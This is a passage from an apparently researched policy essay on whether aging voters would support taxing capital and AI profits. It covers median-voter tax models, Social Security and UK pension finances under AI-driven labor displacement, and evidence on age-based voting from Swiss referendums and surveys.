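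The prediction for 2025 looks much less secure. It describes where taxes would settle in the long run if 2025 demographics persisted, and American policy has hardly moved toward it. In 2017 Congress cut the federal corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 percent. A small change within the model also reverses the prediction. Mateos-Planas notes that Congress has been getting older, and allowing for that raises the decisive voter's age from 49.1 to 49.8, which turns the predicted rise in capital taxes into a fall.

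The two models also differ on why aging would raise the tax. In Mateos-Planas's model, the return on capital depends on how much Americans save. Razin and colleagues assume that capital moves freely between countries and the world market sets the return, so American saving doesn't affect it. AI companies raise money around the world, so the second assumption probably suits them better. If AI pushed up the return on capital while the population aged, people would have a reason to save more, which in Mateos-Planas's model makes them less willing to tax capital.

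### When capital is hard to tax

The models so far assume that a government can collect whatever tax the voters choose. Luo and colleagues changed Meltzer and Richard's model by giving people capital income that the government cannot tax, so only taxes on wages fund the equal grants.

Suppose the capital income of the richest people then rises, and they work less because of it. Average taxable earnings fall toward the median, so the median voter has less to gain from taxing them. In the invented case above, if average earnings at a zero tax rate fell from $60,000 to $50,000 and the median stayed at $40,000, the median voter's preferred rate would drop from 25 to about 17 percent. Total income would be more unequal, but the majority would vote for less redistribution.

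Every rich country taxes some capital income, but the assumption that none is taxed is less extreme than it sounds, because owners can move capital abroad, relabel income as a kind taxed at a lower rate, and deduct the interest on what they borrow. Luo and colleagues cite an estimate, based on American tax returns for 1983, that abolishing taxes on capital income would have cost the government no revenue. They leave open why voters tolerated this.

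In data for 15 rich countries from 1960 to 2007, a typical (one standard deviation) increase in the inequality of capital income went with a fall in government spending of about 2.6 percent of national output. With capital inequality held constant, more unequal wages went with larger government, as Meltzer and Richard had predicted. The measure of capital inequality is indirect, though, because it is the share of all income that goes to the richest 1 percent, and some of that income is salary.

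AI's effect on support for taxing wages would depend on whose wages fall. If AI lowered everyone's pay by the same percentage, the median voter in this model would choose the same tax rate, but it would raise less money. If AI cut the pay of lawyers and software engineers most, average pay would fall toward the median and support for taxing wages would weaken. Neither result applies if the government can tax capital income effectively, because capital income is more concentrated than wages and most people have more to gain from redistributing it.

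### A worked illustration: who gains from a permanent tax on share returns?

None of these models shows directly how a tax on share returns would affect two people of different ages who own the same number of shares. The following calculation is only an illustration, with invented numbers and strong simplifications.

Suppose the government announces a permanent 10 percent tax on the returns to shares and divides the revenue equally among all residents each year. Share prices fall by 10 percent at once, because buyers will pay only for the returns they can keep. Every shareholder, young or old, loses a tenth of the value of their shares. But residents collect the yearly payments only for as long as they live, so older residents can expect to receive fewer of them.

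Let *K* be the average shareholding per resident, *r* the rate at which people discount future money, *g* the annual growth of profits, and *L* the number of years a person has left. Shares worth *K* produce a return of (*r* − *g*)*K* in the first year, and this grows at the rate *g*. Adding up *L* years of dividends and discounting them to the present gives 10 percent of *K*(1 − *e*^(−(*r* − *g*)*L*)). The person's loss is 10 percent of what they own. The tax rate cancels out, so a person gains if their holding is below

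*K* × (1 − *e*^(−(*r* − *g*)*L*))

For example, two people might each own $60,000 in shares in a country where the average is $100,000. The discount rate is 5 percent and profits do not grow. Both lose $6,000 when prices fall, and both then receive $500 a year. Those payments are worth about $9,500 today to someone with 60 years left to live, a net gain of $3,500, but about $5,300 to someone with 15 years left, a net loss of $700. The table shows the break-even holding as a percentage of the average, at the same discount rate.

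| Years left to live | Profits do not grow | Profits grow 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39% | 18% |
| 15 | 53% | 26% |
| 30 | 78% | 45% |
| 60 | 95% | 70% |

People who own no shares gain at any age, and about half of Americans over 75 own none. Someone with the average holding always loses, because part of the revenue goes to residents who are not yet born. For people who own some shares but less than the average, whether they gain depends on their age.

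Growth lowers the thresholds because more of a share's value then depends on profits far in the future. A permanent tax on those profits lowers the share price today, but an older owner will die before most of the dividends funded by the tax are paid. Older shareholders would therefore have more reason to oppose a permanent tax on a fast-growing AI industry than on a stagnant one.

American households own shares and mutual funds worth very roughly $150,000 per resident, excluding workplace savings plans. At that figure, a couple with 15 years left to live would gain from the tax if they owned less than about $158,000 in shares and profits did not grow, or less than about $78,000 if profits grew by 3 percent. A retired couple with a $200,000 retirement account, half of it in shares, falls between these thresholds, so whether they favored the tax would depend on how fast they expected profits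 to grow. Extending the tax to shares in workplace plans and shares owned by foreigners would bring in more revenue per resident and raise the thresholds.

A temporary tax affects the generations more evenly. If everyone knows it will end after 15 years, share prices fall only by the value of 15 years of tax, and anyone who lives that long collects every dividend. They break even if their holding is average. The same break-even point applies to retirees in Razin and colleagues' model, who pay the tax and receive the grant in the same period.

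Concern for heirs can change the result in either direction. The thresholds assume that owners will spend the full value of their shares or care about passing it on. An owner who never sells and doesn't care what the heirs get loses only a tenth of each year's return, and so gains with any holding below the average. Concern for grandchildren can make a bigger difference. If someone with 15 years left cares as much about the dividends of one grandchild, who has 60 years left and no shares, as about their own, the threshold rises from 53 to 148 percent of the average holding. With 3 percent growth, it rises from 26 to 96 percent.

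Tax avoidance works against the policy. If the largest owners avoided enough tax to cut revenue by 30 percent, while ordinary retirees' shares lost just as much value as before, the 53 percent threshold would drop to 37 percent. A tax that discouraged investment would also reduce later profits and wages, and people still working would bear more of that loss.

The result depends most on who receives the money. If the government paid all of it to residents aged 65 and over, who make up 18 percent of the American population, each would receive more than five times as much as if it were split equally among all residents. A person with 15 years left to live would then gain with holdings of up to almost three times the national average, or about 1.4 times with 3 percent growth. If the government spent the money on schools and child care instead, an older person who owned any shares would lose,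 unless they valued what their grandchildren received.

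## Would a shift of income from wages to capital threaten pensions?

Workers' contributions fund pay-as-you-go pensions, so even retirees who own no shares depend on other people's wages. If AI shifts income from wages to profits, these contributions shrink relative to the economy, which gives pensioners a financial reason to want higher taxes on capital. The strength of that reason depends on what a country's pension rules require when contributions fall short.

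### The pension formula

In a system with no reserves and no other revenue, the average pension is

*b* = *c* × *s* × *Y* / *P*

where *c* is the contribution rate on wages, *s* is the labor share, *Y* is national income and *P* is the number of pensioners.

In a hypothetical country with a national income of $100 billion, a labor share of 60 percent, a pension contribution rate of 20 percent and a million pensioners, workers earn $60 billion and pay in $12 billion, so the average pension is $12,000. If the labor share falls to 50 percent and nothing else changes, the average pension falls to $10,000. National income would have to grow by 20 percent, to $120 billion, to restore the $12,000 pension. If the number of pensioners also rose by a tenth, income would have to grow by 32 percent. The government could instead raise the contribution rate from 20 to 24 percent, but the workers paying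 it would already be getting a smaller share of national income.

An economy that grows 2 percent a year expands by 20 percent in a little over nine years, so growth can prevent an outright cut in pensions. But pensioners would still have gone nine years without a raise while national income rose.

### What happens to Social Security in 2032

In 2026, American employers and employees together pay Social Security 12.4 percent of each worker's first $184,500 in wages (Social Security Administration, *Social Security Actuarial Status*, 2026). This tax base is much narrower than the labor share. The *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* puts the program's income, apart from interest, at 12.91 percent of taxable wages and 4.4 percent of GDP, which implies that taxable wages are only about 34 percent of GDP. The tax does not apply to much of what workers receive, including employer health insurance and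 wages above the $184,500 limit.

In 2025 Social Security took in $1,449 billion and paid out $1,609 billion, drawing on its reserves for the difference. The retirement fund will run out in the fourth quarter of 2032, the quarter of a presidential election, and its revenue will then cover 78 percent of benefits, according to the Social Security Administration's *Projection for Combined Trust Funds Remains Consistent with Prior Year* (2026). If Congress let it share the disability fund's reserves, the money would last until 2034, and revenue would then cover 83 percent of benefits. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Social Security Outlook, June 2026* (2026) puts both dates a few months later.

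Once the reserves are gone, the law does not allow Social Security to pay full benefits, so they would be cut without a vote. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes Congress's official forecasts, expects the cut to average 28 percent in the following years, according to CRFB's *Social Security Solvency Can Strengthen the Economy and Budget*. A retired worker receiving the 2026 average of about $2,070 a month would lose about $455 a month with a 22 percent cut and $580 with a 28 percent cut. From then on, the formula describes the system almost exactly.

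Low birth rates explain most of this gap, which would open even without AI, but AI could widen it. According to *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026), a brief from the research organization RAND, AI may displace 10 to 15 percent of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years. If taxable wages ended up a tenth lower than the Trustees expect and scheduled benefits stayed the same, revenue after 2032 would cover about 70 percent of benefits instead of 78. If taxable wages had been a tenth lower in 2025, that year's shortfall would have been nearly $300 billion instead of $160 billion.

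The damage would depend on who lost income. Wenger expects AI to do the most harm to highly paid workers, such as lawyers, software developers and financial professionals. A lawyer who loses a $400,000 job costs Social Security at most $22,900 a year, the same as someone who loses a job paying the taxable maximum of $184,500, while the loss in income tax is far larger. Social Security is therefore less exposed to losses at the top than the rest of the federal budget. It would do worse if AI raised the pay of top earners and reduced everyone else's, because more pay would then fall above the taxable maximum. About 15.8 percent of covered wages were above it in 2023, up from roughly 10 percent in 1983.

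The effect on pensions also depends on whether AI lowers pay or eliminates jobs. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) explain in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that a new retiree's benefit follows wages, but after that it rises only with prices. Lower average pay would therefore shrink the pensions of future retirees, which would close part of the funding gap at their expense. If AI instead eliminated jobs without changing average pay, contributions would fall and scheduled benefits would barely change, so the gap would widen. People who went years without work would also earn smaller pensions. Until the reserves run out, a falling labor share therefore threatens a 45-year-old's pension more than a 75-year-old's.

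### Can AI growth rescue the system?

Official forecasts give AI a small role so far. CBO assumes AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to business-sector productivity growth over the coming decade. The Social Security actuaries' June presentation mentions AI only in an open question about which occupations will grow.

In 2026, the Trustees raised their forecast of productivity growth up to 2035 by 0.05 points a year, and of growth in average real earnings by 0.28 points. Together these changes improved Social Security's 75-year balance by 0.10 percent of taxable wages, against a deficit of 4.42 percent. Alicia Munnell, a pension economist at Boston College, calls the productivity assumption unpersuasive in *Social Security’s Financial Outlook* (2026). The much larger revision to earnings growth also fits poorly with the fear that AI will make productivity grow faster than pay.

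Dynan and colleagues consider much larger effects. They start from CBO's projection that federal debt will rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 30 years, and ask how AI might change it if Congress did nothing.

| Scenario | Extra GDP after 30 years | Who gets the extra income | Change in debt, in points of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared growth | 16% | Everyone, in proportion | −39 |
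| Unequal growth | 16% | The richest fifth | −49 |
| Growth for capital, with permanent job losses | 35% | Capital owners in the richest fifth | −49 |
| The same growth, shared with highly paid workers | 35% | The richest fifth, from capital and labor | −94 |

The economy grows by the same amount in the last two rows, but the debt falls only about half as far when all the extra income goes to capital. This is because Dynan and colleagues assume an effective tax rate of 15 percent on that income, compared with 25.9 percent on the richest fifth's income in general.

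The first row is less reassuring for pensioners than it looks. Of the 39 points, 30 come from government spending growing more slowly than GDP and only 2 from higher revenue relative to GDP. Spending lags partly because the benefits of people who have already retired rise only with prices, while workers' incomes grow faster. Dynan and colleagues doubt that Congress would let such gaps widen for 30 years. If it didn't, much of the improvement would disappear.

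The third row is the worst case for Social Security itself. All the extra income goes to capital, and about 6 percent of workers lose their jobs for good. Total wages would be no higher than without AI, and probably lower, so the payroll tax would raise no more than before, even though the economy would be a third larger. Corporate tax revenue would rise, but it goes to the Treasury, and the retirement fund can pay benefits only from its own revenue and reserves. The federal budget could improve while pensions fell, unless Congress transferred money to the retirement fund.

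Other studies of the whole budget also find that a shift to capital offsets much of the gain from growth. John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab estimate that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion, or 3.3 percent, to federal revenue by 2030, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). The gain would be roughly twice as large if labor kept its present share. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, find that a once-in-a-generation jump in productivity could reduce the annual deficit from about 6 to 2 percent of GDP, but that side effects could offset more than half of that improvement. One of these side effects is longer life from better medicine, which would also raise *P* in the formula.

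All of these estimates assume that someone earns large profits from AI. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026) also considers what happens if competition drives the price of AI down to its cost. Prices would fall across the economy, and there would be little profit to tax in place of the lost wages. Social Security benefits do not fall when prices do, so retirees would be better off at first, but the fund that pays them would empty faster. If a few companies could charge monopoly prices instead, most of the lost wages would become profit, but the corporate tax rate would have to roughly double to match the rate on labor.

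### Britain puts the risk on the budget

British workers and employers pay National Insurance contributions, which nominally fund the state pension, but the government sets the level of the pension separately and can top up the National Insurance Fund from general taxes. Under the triple lock, the pension rises each year by the highest of wage growth, inflation and 2.5 percent. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to keep the triple lock until 2030.

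A falling labor share therefore doesn't reduce the pension. Suppose AI held wage growth to 1 percent a year for ten years while prices rose by 2 percent a year. Wages would go up by about 10 percent and the state pension by 28 percent. Because the government has fixed *b* in the formula, either the contribution rate or revenue from other taxes would have to rise.

Britain collected £528 billion in employment taxes in the 2025/26 tax year, according to AB magazine's *Countries from around the world might need to agree a minimum corporate tax rate*. According to Ritchie's *How much could the UK actually raise from higher taxes?* (2026), total government spending is about £1.4 trillion a year, and an annual wealth tax would raise perhaps £10 billion in an optimistic case. That would replace about 2 percent of the revenue from employment taxes.

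Ben Ansell, a political economist at Oxford, has set out what Britain could do in a paper for the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a center-left think tank. Aging accounts for two thirds of the growth in pressure on the public finances by 2050 and four fifths by 2075, according to City AM's *State pension set to pile pain on next generation of taxpayers*, which reports the paper's findings. The summary in IPPR's *Taxing times* divides Ansell's proposals by how soon Britain might need them. For the next few years, they include taxing capital gains at the same rates as income. For an economy that AI has changed, Ansell offers three taxes:

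- a progressive consumption tax, paired with a tax-free allowance or a basic income;
- a tax on AI tokens, which would need regular audits of AI companies and probably international agreement;
- a tax on unearned returns to AI capital, for the extreme case in which ownership is so concentrated that most people could not keep up their spending without it.

The first resembles Korinek and Lockwood's proposal. Only the third needs AI capital to be within the government's reach, and much AI capital belongs to Americans. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) uses a model in which profits that go to foreign owners affect inequality among a country's residents exactly as if autonomous machines had kept the money. Britain can tax what its residents spend on AI more easily than it can tax the profits of a company in California.

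### Pensions invested in the market

Someone with a funded pension is in the opposite position. Their retirement savings are invested, so they grow if AI raises profits and share prices, and shrink if a tax on those profits lowers share prices.

| Source of retirement income | If income moves from wages to profits | If the government taxes profits more |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security, once reserves run out | Falls with taxable wages | No change unless Congress passes on the money |
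| British state pension | Still rises by at least 2.5% a year | No change, but the government can afford it more easily |
| Invested retirement account | Rises with share prices | Falls with share prices |
| Traditional employer pension | Usually no change | Usually no change |

The effect of a capital tax on people with retirement accounts depends heavily on the type of tax. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) notes that much American capital sits in tax-protected vehicles such as these accounts. The capital gains tax does not apply to sales inside them, so a higher rate would cost their owners little directly. The accounts do not shield their owners from the corporate tax, because companies pay it before any profit reaches shareholders.

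Many retirees depend on both kinds of pension. If Congress permanently raised the corporate tax rate from 21 to 28 percent and shareholders bore the whole cost, after-tax profits and share prices would fall by about 9 percent. An American retiree with the average Social Security benefit and $100,000 in shares would lose $8,900. A 22 percent cut in Social Security would cost the same person about $5,500 a year, which has a present value of about $70,000 over 15 years at a real interest rate of 2 percent. If the tax increase prevented the entire cut, retirees with the average benefit and less than about $790,000 in shares would be better off.

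The tax would not prevent the entire cut, though. Judging by a 2024 CBO estimate, a seven-point increase would raise around $95 billion a year, perhaps a fifth of Social Security's 2033 shortfall. If the tax prevented only a fifth of the cut, the break-even shareholding would drop to about $160,000. That is still more than the typical older account holder has in shares, and many older families have no account at all. A boom in profits from AI would increase the revenue and raise the threshold again. But the calculation holds only if retirees believe the money will go to Social Security.

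### Would pensioners make the connection?

Older voters have had little reason so far to see a shift of income from wages to capital as a threat to their pensions. American Social Security payments rise with prices whatever happens to the labor share, and will do so until the program's reserves run out. Britain's triple lock raises the state pension at least as fast as prices. The Social Security Trustees have put the combined trust funds' depletion date between 2033 and 2035 in each of their last 15 reports, so the latest report gives readers no cause for alarm about AI. When benefit cuts do come close, voters will have good grounds to blame birth rates or Congress before they blame the shift from wages to capital.

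A 2025 tax law suggests how weak the connection is. It gave taxpayers over 65 a temporary extra deduction and made lower income tax rates permanent. Social Security receives the income tax that retirees pay on their benefits, so the law reduced the revenue of the funds that pay them. Social Security's actuaries estimate that the law increased the 75-year deficit by 0.16 percent of taxable wages, more than the new forecasts for productivity and earnings reduced it.

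Ansell's experience in Britain supports the same conclusion. The IPPR paper also proposed that people over 65 who are still working should pay the 2 percent National Insurance charge that younger workers already pay on earnings above £50,270. A pensioner with a £60,000 salary would pay about £200 a year more. Ansell recounts in *My week as a tax radical* that this proposal led to a week of tabloid attacks, angry emails, and a handwritten note in capitals demanding humility. In *Who pays tax after the AI revolution?*, Ansell (2026) observes that the ideas for replacing the tax base if AI erodes it drew no comparable reaction, although they involve far more money and matter more for the future of pensions. People who write to professors are not a representative sample of pensioners, and newspapers chose which proposal to put on the front page. Still, if pensioners saw AI as a danger to their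 pensions, one would expect at least some of the anger to be about AI.

Politicians are not making the connection for them either. Elmendorf, who ran CBO from 2009 to 2015, told The Center Square that there was no sign of Congress grappling with AI's effect on taxes and spending.

Even pensioners who understood the problem might dislike paying for Social Security from general taxes. Dynan and colleagues argue that the program is politically protected by the belief that retirees have earned their benefits through work, and that general-tax funding would undermine that belief. Some American politicians have tried to avoid this by extending the existing payroll tax. A 2023 bill from Representative John Larson would have applied the same 12.4 percent rate to investment income above $400,000 and to earnings above that level.

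### What governments might do instead

Borrowing is the easiest alternative, and the United States already relies on it. Social Security's cash shortfalls added more than $1.5 trillion to federal debt between 2010 and 2025, including interest, and will add another $3.4 trillion by 2032, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank. Once the reserves are gone, Congress would have to change the law to keep borrowing for pensions, but a short bill letting the Treasury cover the gap would spare every retiree a cut without specifying which taxpayers would pay. It would also remove pensioners' reason to care about taxing capital. Interest costs limit how far this can go. In Britain, £1 in every £5 of future generations' taxes is on course to be spent on debt interest, according to IPPR's *Revealed*.

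Higher consumption taxes could raise a lot of money, but nearly everyone pays them, and British governments have tried to avoid such taxes. *Has Britain run out of "other people" to tax?* (Neidle, 2026) describes how both Labour and the Conservatives have raised taxes on groups such as banks, higher earners and owners of second homes while largely shielding the average worker. A consumption tax would raise prices, but Social Security and the British state pension rise with inflation, so the government would compensate poorer pensioners after a delay. Retirees who live on their savings would get no compensation.

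The remaining option is to spend less on the young, which can happen without anyone proposing it. In Dynan and colleagues' scenario of shared growth, the part of the federal budget that Congress sets each year, including education, research and defense, shrinks from 6.1 percent of GDP in 2025 to 4.5 percent in 2056. According to Angelo (2026), in *AI could solve America’s $39 trillion debt crisis*, the Yale Budget Lab found in a May 2026 report that AI could reverse the growth of the national debt only if Washington gave displaced workers no support. In Britain, much of the burden already falls on younger workers. Ansell calculates that a young doctor with a student loan and a salary of £105,000 faces a marginal tax rate of 71 percent, while the political parties compete to promise that nobody living on the state pension alone will pay income tax.

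## Do older people vote as an age group?

Older people vote differently from younger people mainly when a policy pays or charges people of a particular age. The differences are smaller and less consistent on taxes and redistribution in general. Some of these differences reflect when people were born and may disappear as one generation replaces another.

### Swiss referendums

Switzerland offers the best evidence because its citizens vote on national policy several times a year. Each referendum concerns a single proposal, whereas a vote for a party reflects opinions about taxes, immigration, leaders and other matters. After a referendum, pollsters survey roughly 1,000 eligible voters, recording how they voted and their age, income and education.

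Haeuserman and Bonoli (2009), in *Who wants what from the welfare state?*, used these surveys to study votes on social policy. Older voters tended to support spending on the old and oppose spending on the young, as one would expect from self-interest. Ahlfeldt, Maennig and Mueller (2019), in *The Generation Gap in Direct Democracy*, studied 305 referendums on every kind of policy between 1981 and 2017. They identified which answer matched the political left's position in each referendum, then compared otherwise similar voters of different ages.

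| Subject of the vote | Referendums | Fall in support for the left's position between ages 20 and 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Policies for particular ages, such as family allowances, unemployment benefits and the retirement age | 33 | more than 15 points |
| Environment, energy and transport | 48 | about 10 points |
| Other questions of values, such as immigration, foreign policy and the army | 145 | about 6 points |
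| Taxes and public spending | 79 | no steady fall |

The gap between age groups is widest on issues where age determines who benefits. In votes on unemployment benefits and the retirement age, support for the left's position drops sharply at around 60, when many voters stop working and can no longer gain from either. On taxes and spending, support for redistribution is highest among people in their thirties and forties, and lower among 20-year-olds.

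Older people might also vote against new policies because they are used to the old ones. Ahlfeldt and colleagues could test this because more than a third of the votes in their surveys were on right-wing changes. When they compared people who had made the same choice between change and the status quo, the age gap between left and right hardly shrank. The test is weakest for policies aimed at particular ages, where four fifths of votes were on left-wing changes, so habit and self-interest are hard to tell apart.

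### Age or generation?

A single survey cannot show whether people hold a view because of their age or their generation. People who were 70 in 1996 were born around 1926, so if they opposed spending on schools, the reason could have been their age or their having grown up during the Depression. The difference matters for forecasting because an age effect means that today's 40-year-olds will come to vote like today's 70-year-olds, while a cohort effect disappears as that generation dies.

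Repeated surveys help separate the effects of age and year of birth, because researchers can follow each birth cohort as it ages. But everyone's views may also shift over time, and in referendums the proposals change too. Since age equals the current year minus the year of birth, no statistical method can separate the effects of all three without a further assumption.

Ahlfeldt and colleagues try to get around this by ranking the cohorts from most to least left-wing in each period, so a shift that affects everyone equally doesn't change the order. The table shows the study's raw figures over time for Swiss voters born in the 1950s.

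| Decade | Age | Votes for the left's position | Rank among seven age groups (1 = most left-wing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 30s | 51.1% | 2 |
| 1990s | 40s | 50.7% | 3 |
| 2000s | 50s | 50.0% | 4 |
| 2010s | 60s | 46.7% | 5 |

This cohort moved one place to the right every decade, the most that aging alone could produce. The average move across all cohorts was about 60% of that maximum, and it came close to the maximum when people were in their sixties. Ahlfeldt and colleagues conclude that aging itself moves voters to the right.

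Ranks alone can't rule out another explanation, though. If nobody ever changed their mind but each new generation was more left-wing than the last, the newcomers would take first place every decade and push everyone else down one, as in the table. Two facts make this less likely. Swiss voters in their twenties did not become more left-wing over the period. They took the left's side in 56 percent of votes in the 1980s and 49 percent in the 2010s, although the proposals were different. And a steady trend between generations would not explain a sharp drop at retirement age.

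The same study also finds large cohort effects. With age held constant, people born from 1955 to 1959 were further left than those born from 1935 to 1939, by a gap equal to the effect of 32 years of aging. A Swiss voter born in 1957, who is now 69, would therefore be about as far left as someone born in 1937 was at 37. Baby boomers also favored progressive redistribution more than the generations before and after them did. They now make up most of the over-65s, so today's older voters may be more open to redistribution than the older voters in most published research.

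British studies have found similar results. *Ageing and the economy* (Vlandas, McArthur and Ganslmeier, 2021), a review of 143 articles on the politics of aging, reports that people in Britain become somewhat less supportive of redistribution as they age, but that differences between generations are substantially larger. People born between 1945 and 1958 support it more than young people do. Surveys in several European countries in 2004 and 2005 also found more support among people aged 46 and over, especially those who did not own property. In the United States, older people were less supportive.

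### Older residents and school budgets

American school spending is the classic test of whether older voters act in their own interest, because local taxpayers of all ages pay for schools, but few older people still have children in them. In a 1997 article on American states between 1960 and 1990, the economist James Poterba found that states spent less per child as the share of older residents grew. The effect was larger where the older residents and the schoolchildren came from different racial groups.

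Later research only partly supports the finding. According to Vlandas and colleagues, one study confirmed it for states but found a weaker relationship among school districts, and another found none among counties. The district result should count for more than the county result because districts set school budgets. If older people voted down spending wherever they were numerous, the effect should be strong among districts. It may be weaker there because good schools raise house prices, which gives older homeowners a reason to pay for them.

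Opinion surveys also disagree, depending on how researchers account for differences between generations. One American study found, after adjusting for generation, that older people were more supportive of education spending, and two others concluded that each new generation of retirees was more supportive of schools than the last. But a comparison of 22 countries between 1985 and 2006 found that older people were less supportive even after a similar adjustment.

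The most informative evidence comes from the timing of votes. When American school districts hold funding referendums separately from the main elections, fewer young people turn out, so the electorate is older and the proposals are less likely to pass. In Texas, where older residents are exempt from increases in local property taxes for schools, the timing made no difference to the result. Vlandas and colleagues take this as a sign that part of older people's opposition disappears when they don't have to pay. Texas is only one state, but the result suggests that many older voters who reject a school tax do so mainly because they would have to pay it.

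### Age compared with income, housing and party

Age matters about as much as income for people's views on public spending, although the balance varies by policy. Busemeyer, Goerres and Weschle, in *Attitudes towards redistributive spending in an era of demographic ageing*, used a 1996 survey of about 18,500 people in 13 countries, with East and West Germany counted separately. The survey included a reminder that much higher spending might require higher taxes. The age gap in the table is the difference in support for more spending between retired people and workers aged 30 to 59. The income gap is the difference between people at the 30th and 70th percentiles of income in their country. Both are averages across countries, in percentage points.

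| More spending on | Age gap | Income gap | Largest age gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 7 | 3 | United States, 18 |
| Pensions | 6 | 7 | East Germany, 16 |
| Unemployment benefits | 5 | 9 | Sweden, 13 |
| Health care | 4 | 4 | United States, 11 |

Comparing the richest and poorest households would have produced larger income gaps, so the table probably understates how much income matters. The United States had the largest age gaps overall, while Spain, Italy and West Germany had the smallest. The gap on education between American retirees and American students under 30 reached 29 points.

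Self-interest doesn't explain the pension results well. Retirees in East Germany and France wanted more pension spending than workers did, but those in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand wanted less, by 6 to 13 points. As Browning argued, workers approaching retirement have their own reasons to support larger pensions. The survey is also 30 years old, so people who are 70 now were 40 then and belonged to the group that Busemeyer and colleagues compared with retirees.

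Age gaps can be much larger in party politics, and they can change quickly. Breckwoldt's *The Political Impact of the UK's Ageing Population* compares two British elections. In 2010, the Conservatives won 30 percent of voters aged 18 to 24 and 44 percent of those aged 65 and over. In 2019, they won 21 percent of the youngest group and 67 percent of those aged 70 and over. The two polls used different age groups, but that can't explain why the gap grew from 14 to 46 points. Nine years is also too short for aging or the arrival of new generations to explain it. The political argument had changed, above all through Brexit, which about six in ten over-65s supported.

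British voters also divided by housing in 2019. Ipsos estimates that about 57 percent of outright homeowners voted Conservative, compared with 31 percent of private renters. Outright owners tend to be old, so the housing gap and the age gap each partly reflect the other. Breckwoldt suggests that ownership may be widening the political divide between generations, as older owners vote to protect their wealth and younger renters vote for a chance to buy. Household income made less difference. In YouGov's figures, the Conservatives did about 5 points better among households earning under £20,000 than among those earning over £70,000.

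Party divides Americans on taxing the rich more than age usually does. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about 74 percent of Democrats and 43 percent of Republicans wanted higher taxes on household incomes above $400,000. That 31-point gap is larger than any difference Busemeyer and colleagues found between retirees and workers. However, people choose a party partly because of its tax policy, so party does not cause all of the gap.

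### Taxes on wealth and inheritance

Researchers have studied older people's views on spending far more than their views on taxing wealth. The closest evidence on taxing wealth comes from seventeen of the Swiss referendums, which concerned how progressive taxes should be. Ahlfeldt and colleagues found no clear trend with age in how people voted on them.

Switzerland has also voted directly on inheritance taxes. A 2015 proposal would have imposed a national tax of 20 percent on inheritances above 2 million francs and given two thirds of the revenue to the state pension. Pensioners had an obvious reason to support it, but 71 percent of voters rejected it. Even if people aged 65 and over had cast a third of the votes and all voted no, more than half of younger voters must also have voted no, so the tax would have failed without older voters. In 2025, 78 percent rejected a 50 percent tax on inheritances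 above 50 million francs, which almost nobody would have paid. That tax would also have failed without older voters.

People also want to tax some kinds of wealth more than others. Raymond Fisman and colleagues (2020) asked Americans how much tax hypothetical people should pay. The answers implied an annual tax of about 3 percent on inherited wealth, but only 0.8 percent on wealth from savings. Many retirees think of their own wealth as savings, so they may accept a tax on heirs or sudden fortunes but resent one that seems to punish saving. Information about who pays a tax can also change people's views. In an experiment that Ilyana Kuziemko and colleagues published in 2015, support for the American estate tax more than doubled when people learned how few estates pay it.

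A tax that reaches ordinary homes, however, can provoke strong opposition. During the 2017 British election campaign, the Conservatives proposed counting the value of people's houses when charging them for care at home, with payment postponed until after death and £100,000 protected for heirs. The proposal would have affected millions of families who did not think of themselves as rich. Opponents called it a "dementia tax", and the prime minister, Theresa May, partly retreated within days. The episode contributed to the loss of her parliamentary majority, according to Alexander-Shaw in *Interrogating the Political Economy of Age*.

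Young people's support for taxing wealth may not last. Breckwoldt cites an estimate that £5.5 trillion could pass to heirs in Britain between 2020 and 2050, and expects some who now criticize their elders' wealth to change their minds once they inherit it. Others will inherit nothing, so the division between old and young would become one between heirs and everyone else of the same age. Future older voters could then be more divided over wealth taxes than today's are.

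### Grandchildren, fairness and party loyalty

Many older people support spending that will never benefit them. Alexander-Shaw reports that four in ten British pensioners want more spending on education, while only three in ten want more on pensions. The triple lock makes this comparison less striking because it already raises pensions every year, but the figures still show that many pensioners consider more than their own income.

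Family ties are one reason older people may not vote as an age group. Vlandas and colleagues describe research in which older people's support for public childcare varied with how much contact they had with their grandchildren. Researchers in Norway did not find a similar link between younger people's family ties and their support for elderly care. If older people care more about their descendants than their descendants care about them, there is less reason to expect conflict between generations. But concern for grandchildren can also lead people to defend inheritances, so it doesn't always increase support for redistribution.

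Support for public spending also depends on who pays for it. In a 2014 survey, researchers asked people in eight Western European countries whether the government should spend more on education, and randomly varied which costs the question mentioned. About 2,000 people answered each version.

| More spending on education, even if it means | Support, under 35 | Support, 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
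| No cost mentioned | 78% | 68% |
| Higher taxes | 57% | 53% |
| More public debt | 47% | 40% |
| Cuts in areas such as pensions | 31% | 21% |

Higher taxes reduced support at every age, but the gap between young and old was smallest in that version, at 4 points. Only about a fifth of older people would accept cuts to programs such as pensions, and most young people wouldn't either. The age difference in support for such cuts depended on trust in other people. Among women without children at home who trusted others most, predicted support was 27 percent at age 38 and 25 percent at 71. Among those who trusted others least, it fell from 26 to 13 percent between the same ages.

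Beliefs about fairness can also lead people of different ages to vote the same way. After Swiss voters approved an extra monthly pension payment in 2024, researchers at the Center for Democracy Aarau found that social justice stood out among voters' motives. However, a voter may call a policy fair because it benefits them, and this is hard to detect in surveys of motives.

Party loyalty, by contrast, can lead people to accept policies they dislike. According to Vlandas and colleagues, people change parties less as they get older, so parties with loyal older supporters may have some freedom to adopt policies those supporters oppose. The care proposal damaged the Conservatives in the 2017 election, yet YouGov estimated that 69 percent of voters aged 70 and over still chose them. Older Republicans or Conservatives might similarly oppose a tax on AI profits because their party does, even if they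 own no shares, or accept one if their party proposed it.

### Do older voters rule?

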